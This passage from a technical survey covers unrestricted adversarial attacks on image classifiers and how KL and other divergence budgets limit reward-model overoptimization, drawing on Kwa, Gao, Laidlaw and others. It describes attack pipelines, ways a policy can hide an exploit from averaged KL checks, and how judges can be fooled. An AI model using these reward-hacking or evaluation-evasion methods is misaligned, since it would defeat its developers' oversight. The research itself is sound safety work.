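All three versions need human judges to decide what an image shows, because outside a small norm ball a computer cannot reuse an existing image's label. For the narrow sense, the judges must also decide whether the image looks altered, which no formula can reliably determine either.

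Even under the broad meaning of "adversarial example", an attack on an image classifier only succeeds if the input has a correct label. Researchers have long known that networks confidently assign some patterns of noise to a class, but Brown and colleagues would not count these as adversarial examples, because noise has no correct class. A reward model, however, is wrong if it gives a high score to a string of random characters, because the string is a bad answer to almost any question and its true reward is low. An adversary who may submit anything therefore has more ways to succeed against a reward model than against a classifier of birds and bicycles.

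### Images made from scratch

Song and colleagues needed a way to produce new images whose labels were probably right. They trained a generative model $g(z,y)$, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ and a class $y$ into a new image of that class. To make a handwritten 3 that a network misreads, the attack goes as follows:

1. Draw a random list $z^0$, from which the generator makes an ordinary 3.
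2. Adjust the numbers to raise the probability that the network under attack gives to a wrong digit.
3. Penalize any number that moves more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ from its starting value. Otherwise the search might end at the same image every time.
4. Penalize images that a separate classifier, trained together with the generator, no longer reads as a 3.
5. Show the result to five people, and count it as a success only if most of them see a 3.

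Steps 2 to 4 minimize a single loss. With $f$ for the network under attack, $c$ for the separate classifier, $s$ for the intended class, $w$ for the wrong one and $m$ for the length of $z$, it is

$$-\log f(w \mid g(z,s)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\,0\} - \lambda_2 \log c(s \mid g(z,s)).$$

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST networks with certificates guaranteeing that no attack within an L-infinity radius of 0.1 could succeed on more than 5.8% of digits for one network and 35.0% for the other. They made 10,000 images to fool each network, and people read 88.8% and 86.6% of them, respectively, as the intended digit. Song and colleagues point out that the certificates were still valid, since they covered only images within that radius of existing digits.

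These percentages are not directly comparable. The certificate limits the share of existing digits that an attacker could alter successfully. Song and colleagues started with images that the network already misclassified and measured how many of them people accepted, so their figure depends on the quality of the generator as much as on the weakness of the network. Still, the nearly 9,000 readable digits that a certified network gets wrong show that the certificate gives little assurance about new images.

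Adversarially trained networks did no better. When Song and colleagues targeted a particular wrong digit, 85.2% of their images succeeded against the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, compared with 10.4% for the best published attack within the network's L-infinity limit. For a network that classified face photographs by gender, the success rates were 91.1% and 20.5%.

When people saw a synthetic image beside a real digit, they picked out the synthetic one 77% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. PGD can reach a similar success rate against the certified networks if the radius is large enough, but people then picked out the altered digit 88% to 93% of the time.

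Most of the errors were also specific to the network under attack. Song and colleagues took images that had fooled the Mądry network and whose labels people had confirmed, and showed them to five other networks, which classified 77% to 95% of them correctly. A network with the same design but no adversarial training did best. Adding a little optimized noise to the images lowered accuracy to between 63% and 85%. A second reward model might likewise catch many answers that exploit the first, at least until someone optimizes against both.

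The attack is not fully unrestricted. It removes the norm ball around the image, but step 3 adds a soft constraint that keeps $z$ near $z^0$. Song and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the network's nearly linear response to $z$, much as Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of their attack to a nearly linear response to the input.

### Changes of pose, colour and style

A simpler approach is to change one meaningful property of a real image. Rotating or shifting a photograph is about the easiest case. A few numbers describe the whole change, so the attacker can try a grid of angles and positions without computing gradients. Brown and colleagues note that a defence against small changes to every pixel does not protect a network against small rotations.

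Researchers have done more work on colour. Fazlija and colleagues describe an early method that separates an image into hue, saturation and brightness, then shifts only the first two. This can produce green skin or a purple sky. Later methods recolour regions selectively, because a wall could be almost any colour but a face could not. Others change the texture of objects or the hair colour in a portrait.

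The most recent methods in their comparison use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Many diffusion models work on a compressed representation of the image. An attacker can encode a photograph into this representation, adjust it until the target network makes a mistake, and decode it again. A small adjustment to the representation changes edges, textures or whole objects in the decoded image. Some of these attacks place a norm limit on the compressed representation but not on the pixels.

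AdvPP, a method from 2024, treats the attack as drawing samples from a probability distribution. For an original image $x_0$ and a wrong label $w$, it draws

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid w)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_0).$$

The first factor is large where the network under attack favours the wrong label. The second, which comes from a generative model, is large where $x$ plausibly has the same content as $x_0$. The formula sets no radius around $x_0$, so an image to which the generative model assigns very low probability can still appear, but only if the network favours the wrong label strongly enough to compensate.

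### Do people notice?

The inventors of such attacks have often described the results as imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues found that many had not tested this on people, and that those who had did not have enough good data to support the claim. They therefore tested three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks on 346 people. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and a comprehension check. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), along with six attention checks. The attacks targeted an ImageNet network trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 4/255.

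The researchers tested whether the average ratings of real and altered images were equivalent, meaning that they differed by at most 0.2 points. They used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference with the usual statistical test does not prove that two groups are the same. All six attacks failed the equivalence test.

| Attack | Type | Images that fooled the network | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images | Gap |
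|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Even for AdvPP, the gap is more than five times the tolerance. The attack that fooled the network most often was also the easiest for people to spot, and the least noticeable attack rarely worked.

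The participants knew that some images were altered and were looking for signs of it, so a casual viewer would presumably miss more. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the robust network may also have forced the attacks into cruder changes than an ordinary one would have. The participants judged only whether an image looked altered, not what it showed, so their answers don't establish how often the original label still applied. This matters most for ACA, whose images often resembled the originals only vaguely.

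A study like this costs about £215 per attack, while using a language model instead of human judges costs less than five dollars. The researchers tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which recognized about 90% of altered images from four of the attacks but only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. Standard automatic measures of image quality did worse, and their combined score ranked Natural Color Fool first. A newer model might well do better than GPT-4o, but an adversary can also fool any network that replaces the human judges.

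### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest to measure robustness in the broad sense. The deliberately easy task was to decide whether an image shows a bird or a bicycle. Attackers had the network's code and parameters and could submit any image.

A network could also abstain. It made a confident mistake only if every human judge agreed on one label and the network gave the other. One confident mistake broke a defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money. Brown and colleagues required 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary images so that a network could not abstain on everything, but they did not limit abstentions outside that set.

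The rules require unanimous judges, so a disputed image never counts as an error, and they allow abstention, so a network can be safe without being right about every strange picture. A reward model can do something roughly equivalent to abstaining by giving a low score to any answer unlike those it learned from. The developer would lose some good answers, but optimization would not push the policy toward bad answers of that kind. The proxy's score of 10 for answer J is the equivalent of a confident mistake.

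Before the main contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks: two that changed pixels and one that used grid search to find rotations and shifts. The scoreboard in the contest's code repository, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists each network's accuracy on the 80% of images where it was most confident. An ordinary network trained on birds and bicycles scored 98.8% on unaltered images, 49.5% on rotated and shifted images, and under 10% against each pixel attack. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on every test.

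The organizers wrote that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest, but it seems never to have opened. The repository still describes the launch as in preparation, and its listing on Good First Issue, an index of software projects, dates the last code change to September 2020. Nobody therefore knows how the perfect entry would have done against people who could study it and submit whatever they wanted. Brown and colleagues had expected many warm-up entries to work only against the fixed attacks.

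### The 2021 ImageNet competition

A competition that did take place tested attackers instead of defenders, and used the narrow meaning of "unrestricted". *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports that about a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. Each team had to alter given photographs so that networks it could not inspect would misclassify them. In the first two rounds, the score was the attack success rate multiplied by automatic measures of how natural the altered images looked and how closely they resembled the originals. In the final, people compared each successful image with its original, giving it no points if its meaning had changed and otherwise scoring its visual quality.

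Three of the top five teams, including the winner, used L-infinity perturbations. The winning team tried radii from 4 to 64 brightness levels and kept the smallest that fooled its own set of test networks. The fourth- and fifth-place teams allowed changes of up to 32 and 16 levels. The runner-up had the lowest success rate of the five in both earlier rounds, but it concentrated its changes in fine detail, to which the eye is less sensitive. None of the five changed an object's pose or made an image from scratch.

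The scoring explains much of this, because judges who see the altered photograph next to the original will tend to reward small changes, whatever the rules allow. The target networks in the first two rounds also had only light protection, such as blurring, so attackers had little need for more elaborate methods. At least for images on which the winner needed its largest setting, the radii were still 4 to 16 times the one commonly used to test ImageNet defences.

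### Comparison and proof without a bound

Critics object that results about unrestricted adversaries are hard to compare and that no defence against them can be proven to work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* about language models, where researchers almost always let attackers submit any text. Without a fixed radius, it is unclear which attacks should count. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence gets harmful text but has not revealed much of a weakness.

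Of the six attacks in SCOOTER, Natural Color Fool is the best at fooling the network and AdvPP is the best at avoiding notice. Any overall ranking therefore depends on how the researcher weighs these two goals.

Rando and colleagues add that part of the problem is the judge, which is now often a language model that decides whether an output is harmful. An attack may fool both its target and the judge, in which case it looks like a failure. A developer could also build the same judge into the defence and block whatever it flags, which would guarantee the defence a perfect score.

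Gilmer and colleagues reply that a precise bound has not made comparisons trustworthy in practice. By 2018, researchers had shown that 18 defences against small changes were weaker than originally reported. Gilmer and colleagues propose instead to collect families of transformations that preserve content, keep some of them out of training, and test the network on those. For example, a defender might train on rotations and colour shifts, then test on images with lines drawn across them. Laboratories could use the same held-out families, just as they use the same radius. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a random transformation usually does less damage than one chosen by an adversary, so passing such a test is only a first step.

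An adversary can also be bounded without a norm. A rule that allows rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 5 pixels in each direction is as exact as a radius of 8/255. In whole degrees and whole pixels, it allows 61 × 11 × 11 = 7,381 versions of each image. A computer can check them all, which is impossible for a norm ball, but the result covers only rotations and shifts. Other researchers limit changes by a learned measure of how different two images look, and train networks against changes within that limit, although this bound depends on another network. Gilmer and colleagues prefer to base the limits on real attackers, and give the example of a spam filter built to withstand deliberate misspellings, a common trick at the time.

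Rando and colleagues report that some researchers think the unbounded problem may be simpler in one respect, because a language model has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas an image classifier must still be able to give every label when it is correct. This difference helps if the forbidden outputs are easy to recognize, but it helps less with a reward model, which has to give high scores to some answers and low scores to others that may look very similar.

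The objection about proofs is harder to answer. A proof that a classifier is right about every possible image would need a formula for the correct label, and anyone who had that formula could use it as the classifier. Brown and colleagues accept this and instead count a defence as good if skilled people with full access fail to break it for 90 days. For a reward model, the missing formula is the true reward, so developers have to search for bad answers that score highly and have people judge the results.

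## Optimization limited by probability instead of distance

The usual penalty for drifting from the base policy is neither a norm ball nor a rule about what an output must look like. It depends only on probabilities. For a prompt $x$, a trained policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

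Researchers can estimate the KL divergence between the trained policy and the base policy by sampling answers from the trained policy, calculating how many times more likely each answer is under the trained policy than under the base policy, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. The divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical.

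A developer can use it in two ways. One is to subtract it from the proxy reward, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The other is to maximize the proxy reward while keeping the divergence, averaged over prompts, below a fixed KL budget $K$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, compares the two and notes that their solutions have the same form. The best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the budgeted version, $K$ determines $\beta$.

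Under this formula, the penalized policy is sensitive to $\beta$. Suppose all answers score the same except one, which scores 10 points higher and has a base probability of one in a million. The best policy produces that answer about 2% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 99.8% of the time when $\beta = 0.5$.

### What the budget measures

If the base policy gives a certain kind of answer with probability $p$, a policy that always gives that kind of answer has a divergence from the base policy of at least $\log(1/p)$. This minimum depends only on $p$. Suppose the base policy refuses a request for tax advice 5% of the time. A policy that always refuses then has a divergence of at least 3.0 nats, even if the refusal has no word in common with a good answer. If only one base answer in 100 million misspells "the" in its first sentence, a policy that always makes this mistake has a divergence of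 at least 18.4 nats, although each answer is two characters away from an ordinary one.

A change that is small in KL divergence can therefore be large in norm, and vice versa. A KL budget also has no centre, because it compares whole distributions rather than an answer with an original. It rules out an output completely only if the base policy gives that output zero probability. Language models normally give every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so every string remains available, though making one more likely uses some of the budget.

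### An exploit with a base probability of one in a million

Take an exploit (a bad answer that the reward model scores highly) with base probability $p = 10^{-6}$. The cheapest way to produce it a fraction $\alpha$ of the time is to leave the relative probabilities of all other answers alone. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use a calculation of this kind, which comes to

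$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}.$$

| Share of outputs that are the exploit | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 13.8 |

The KL divergence is 13.8 nats if the policy always produces the exploit, but only about 1.06 nats if it produces the exploit 10% of the time. At 10%, the policy has made the exploit 100,000 times more likely, but the divergence uses the logarithm of that factor, 11.5, and gives it a weight of only a tenth in the average.

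When the budget is an average over prompts, the policy can concentrate its changes on some of them. With an average budget of 1.38 nats, it could leave its responses to 90% of prompts unchanged and always produce the exploit on the other 10%. A developer who looked only at the average could not tell this from a small change on every prompt.

Best-of-n reaches the exploit by brute force. With $n$ equal to one million, at least one of the draws is the exploit with probability $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%. Researchers commonly compute the divergence of best-of-n from the formula

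$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 12.8 nats here. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper limit and not, as many papers had assumed, the exact value. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Its divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when the same output rarely turns up twice among the draws, as is typical of long answers and moderate $n$. For the exploit, assuming it has the highest score of all, their sharper bound is 12.79 nats, so the correction is tiny.

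Best-of-n also uses the budget inefficiently. A policy that produced the exploit 63% of the time and otherwise behaved like the base policy would need only 8.1 nats. Best-of-n uses the rest to raise the scores of the other answers.

The budget limits how often the finished policy may produce the exploit, but training still has to find it. A reinforcement learning run that samples 100,000 answers from something close to the base policy has only a 10% chance of producing this exploit. If nothing in similar answers leads training toward it, the policy may never use it, however large the budget.

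### How much false reward a budget allows

The cost of one exploit does not show how much false reward a policy could collect across all its outputs. For that, we need an assumption about how the proxy's error $e$ is distributed when the base policy writes the answers. Let $\mu$ be its mean. The error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if, for every number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp(t(e-\mu))\big] \le \exp(t^2\sigma^2/2).$$

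Roughly, large errors must be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The bound then follows in four steps.

1. For any function $f$ of the answer, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp f]$. To see this, rewrite the last expectation as an average over $\pi$ of $\exp(f - \log(\pi/\pi_0))$, and use the fact that the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms.
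2. Choose $f = t(e-\mu)$ with $t$ positive. If the divergence is at most $K$, then $t\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mu) \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$.
3. Divide by $t$, which gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mu \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$.
4. This holds for every positive $t$, so pick the one that makes the right side smallest, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$.

The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

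With $\sigma = 1$, a budget of 1 nat allows at most 1.4 points of false reward, 4 nats allow at most 2.8, and 16 nats allow at most 5.7. Aouad and colleagues use the same steps to limit the gain in true reward, and Mroueh proves the limit for any reward that is sub-Gaussian under the base policy. The limit holds for every training method.

A developer can apply the bound to the true reward, which must rise by at least the gain in proxy reward minus $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. If the proxy reward has risen by 4 points, $K$ is 2 nats, and $\sigma$ is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 2 points.

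$\sigma$ is hard to determine, and it can be much larger than the ordinary standard deviation. Suppose the one-in-a-million exploit has an error of 10 and every other answer has an error of 0. The standard deviation of the error is then 0.01, but the smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies the definition is about 1.9. That $\sigma$ gives a bound of 10 for 13.8 nats, which is exactly the false reward of a policy that always produces the exploit. A developer who used the standard deviation would expect at most 0.05. If the developer estimated the standard deviation from 10,000 sampled answers, the estimate would most likely be zero, because the sample would not include the exploit.

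### Heavy-tailed error

For some distributions of error, no value of $\sigma$ is large enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target and any budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

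The construction takes the outputs whose error exceeds a threshold $t$ and raises their combined probability to $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. Each of these outputs adds more than $t$ points, so together they add more than about $c$ to the average. As $t$ grows, the policy produces them less often, and its KL divergence from the original policy falls toward zero. Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for every $t$ above 1, and that $c$ is 10.

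| Threshold | Base probability of a larger error | New probability | Rise in average error | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 come from a distribution practically identical to the base policy, so the true reward hardly changes unless the remaining outputs are catastrophic. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, even the first row would be out of reach, because producing errors above 100 a tenth of the time would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats.

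Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy reward goes to infinity while the true reward ends up no better than the base policy's. But they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the base policy's true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty coefficient shrinks toward zero.

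The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training would more likely let the divergence grow along with the reward. A model that reads texts of limited length has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The practical question is whether they look heavy-tailed over the range an optimizer can reach.

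To find out, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal for the smaller model on random tokens and for the larger one on the chat model's texts. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

Since random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, they also ran a search that swapped tokens to raise the larger model's score. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but its probability under the chat model was about one in $10^{582}$. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. With nearly the same KL divergence, a policy could always produce an exploit that had a one-in-a-million probability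 under the chat model. For this reward model, then, a KL budget appears to be a real obstacle to strange strings of tokens, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a better search might find a string that scores higher or is less improbable.

Light tails do not guarantee a good outcome, because errors in real reward models probably depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality, but whose error varies a lot for middling answers and is zero for very good and very bad ones. Strong selection on that proxy picks middling answers whose scores are raised by error, since these are much more common than answers good enough to get the same score without error. The true reward therefore stops improving even though no tail is heavy.

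### Stricter budgets

The KL divergence is lenient toward rare exploits because it takes the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} - 1\Big].$$

Raising the probability of the one-in-a-million exploit to 10% gives a KL divergence of 1.06 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000. A chi-squared limit of 1 would allow the exploit in at most about one in 1,000 outputs.

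The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also gives a simpler bound for this budget. Average error rises by at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the error under the base policy. In the heavy-tailed example above, $s$ is about 0.87, so a chi-squared budget of 1 limits the rise to about 0.87, whereas no KL budget limits it. If the tails are heavy enough to make $s$ infinite, the chi-squared bound fails too. Even when $s$ is finite, a developer would have trouble estimating it if most of it came from exploits too rare to appear in a sample.

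Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this idea into a guarantee about the true reward. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation $\rho$ on the base policy's behaviour. If $G$ is the gain in true reward and $\hat G$ the gain in proxy reward, each in units of its own standard deviation under the base policy, then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\hat G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

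This guarantee weakens quickly under best-of-n sampling. Mroueh proves that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which grows roughly like $n/2$, whereas its KL divergence grows like $\log n$. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. Best-of-4 then raises the proxy reward by 1.03 standard deviations and is guaranteed to raise the true reward by at least 0.44. The guaranteed gain drops to 0.19 with best-of-16. With best-of-64 the bound is negative, so the true reward might still rise, but the correlation alone no longer proves that it does.

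Laidlaw and colleagues compared the KL and chi-squared penalties on language models, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The gap between the two penalties was smaller than the standard deviation across the five KL runs, which was 0.27, so this is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for language models.

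In tasks with many steps, what the penalty compared mattered more. A policy can choose nearly the same action as the base policy at every step and still end up in very different states. In one task, the policy gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of the insulin. A policy that gave slightly too little at each step drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the choice of action did not improve on the base policy, but penalizing differences in how often the policy reached each state and took each action cut the loss by about a third, with either KL or chi-squared. The two comparisons are equivalent when the policy writes a single answer.

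A quantilizer has a stricter limit still. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Jessica Taylor proposed it at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as an alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the resulting cap, which holds for every single output:

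$$\pi(y) \le \frac{\pi_0(y)}{q}.$$

A 1% quantilizer can make nothing more than 100 times likelier, so it produces the one-in-a-million exploit at most once in 10,000 outputs.

A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99, but other policies with the same divergences could produce the exploit far more often.

| Limit on the policy | Largest share of outputs that can be the exploit |
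|---|---|
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 1% |
| No output over 100 times likelier | 0.01% |

Best-of-$n$ also has a cap of the third kind, because an output is at most $n$ times as likely to appear among $n$ draws as in one. Best-of-100 therefore produces the exploit no more often than a 1% quantilizer does. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to the same KL divergence has no such cap, so it may not be as well protected from rare exploits.

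The cap limits harm that the proxy leaves out. If that harm is never negative, a 1% quantilizer causes at most 100 times as much of it on average as the base policy does. Taylor proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee when only the base policy's average harm is known. But a hundredfold increase may be unacceptable if the base policy is already somewhat harmful, and the factor multiplies over repeated decisions. Three independent choices by a 1% quantilizer can make a sequence a million times more likely, so a one-in-a-million sequence can become common. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that quantilizers handle badly.

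The guarantee also assumes a limit on how much the proxy underestimates the true reward. Carey shows that, without this assumption, imitating the base policy is the only strategy with any guarantee. He also tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simple games. In all three, they had higher true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy, but only one quantilizer, in one game, clearly beat imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

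### Overoptimization measured against KL

These bounds describe the worst that could happen within a budget. To see what training actually does, Gao and colleagues measured the gold reward as a function of the divergence, in the experiment that most later work builds on. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The main policy had 1.2 billion and answered a broad range of written instructions. They optimized the policy against each proxy with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning by PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, so the policy could drift as far as training took it.

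One of their examples is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward but a lower gold reward than the average answer. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, explained at some length. It had the highest proxy reward, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge, so that model was apparently fallible too. All three answers are in ordinary English, as expected when selecting among a base policy's own outputs.

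Averaged over many prompts, the results were smooth. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the base policy's reward to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves to the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods ($\beta$ is no longer the penalty coefficient). $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly it then bends down. The best-of-n curve was chosen after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

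On the best-of-n curve, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the base policy's level at twice that $d$, which is four times the KL divergence. On the reinforcement learning curve, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to the base level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues used the second curve to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training. If the constants stay the same and the distances of successive rounds add up, $k$ rounds raise the final gold reward by $\beta d\log k$.

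The best-of-n curve is hard to reconcile with sub-Gaussian error over a long range. At higher divergences the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to $d$, while the gold reward has a term that falls with $d^2$, which is the KL divergence $K$. The false reward therefore contains a part that grows in proportion to $K$, but the sub-Gaussian bound allows it to grow only with $\sqrt{K}$. Either the curve must flatten somewhere beyond the tested range, or large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. The error distribution need not be heavy-tailed, though. If the chance of a large error falls off exponentially, the largest of $n$ errors grows roughly in proportion to $\log n$.

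Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, both while that reward was rising and while it was falling. The KL of best-of-n grows with $\log n$, whereas under reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that growth may come from changes in style that affect neither reward. A small, targeted change can instead have a large effect on reward while adding little KL, as the 10% exploit does. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimized. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two rewards at first but reached a higher peak gold reward.

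Gao and colleagues also tried several KL penalties in reinforcement learning. A penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but the gold reward at that divergence was no better. All the policies moved along the same curve, and those with stronger penalties stopped earlier, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. They caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. It fits the later language-model results of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose unpenalized policy may have gone far past the peak in true reward, near which the penalized ones stopped. If so, the penalty protects the developer only when its strength is right, and choosing that strength requires some measure of the true reward.

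### How the useful budget grows with the data

A developer who cannot see the peak might still be able to estimate where it lies from the size of the dataset. This is the aim of the analysis by Aouad and colleagues, whose limit on the gain from $M$ comparisons also involves the budget. Each prompt in their model makes a fraction $p$ of a large pool of possible answers relevant. If $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the normally distributed true rewards, the gain over the base policy is at most

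$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit is the sub-Gaussian bound, and the second comes from the number of answers in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about answers outside the comparisons, so a policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer in them. The highest of $m$ normally distributed rewards lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

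Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget misses some of the available gain, while a larger one adds nothing and risks overoptimization. With ten times as many comparisons, $K$ should increase by only about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many draws.

The theorem proves only the first half of that warning. For the matching lower limit, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data. With this proxy, a budget that is too large brings no extra gain but does no harm. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal.

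The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons, $M$, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues increased $n$ up to 8,192 (about 8 nats) and recorded the highest gold reward reached. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$, 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$, and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. With noisy labels, the $\log M$ curve fitted that proxy slightly better than the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve. The data clearly rule out fast growth, but they distinguish the two slow curves only weakly, and mainly for the larger proxies.

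The advice about the budget concerns where the peak occurs, but these fits concern only its height, and the support for its location is mostly theoretical. Aouad and colleagues also used no human judgments and trained no policy. Besides best-of-n, they reweighted a fixed pool of 8,192 sampled answers per prompt to imitate the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. An exploit that appears once in a million samples would be missing from more than 99% of such pools, and neither method could have selected it from those pools, whatever its score.

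## What optimizers find in language reward models

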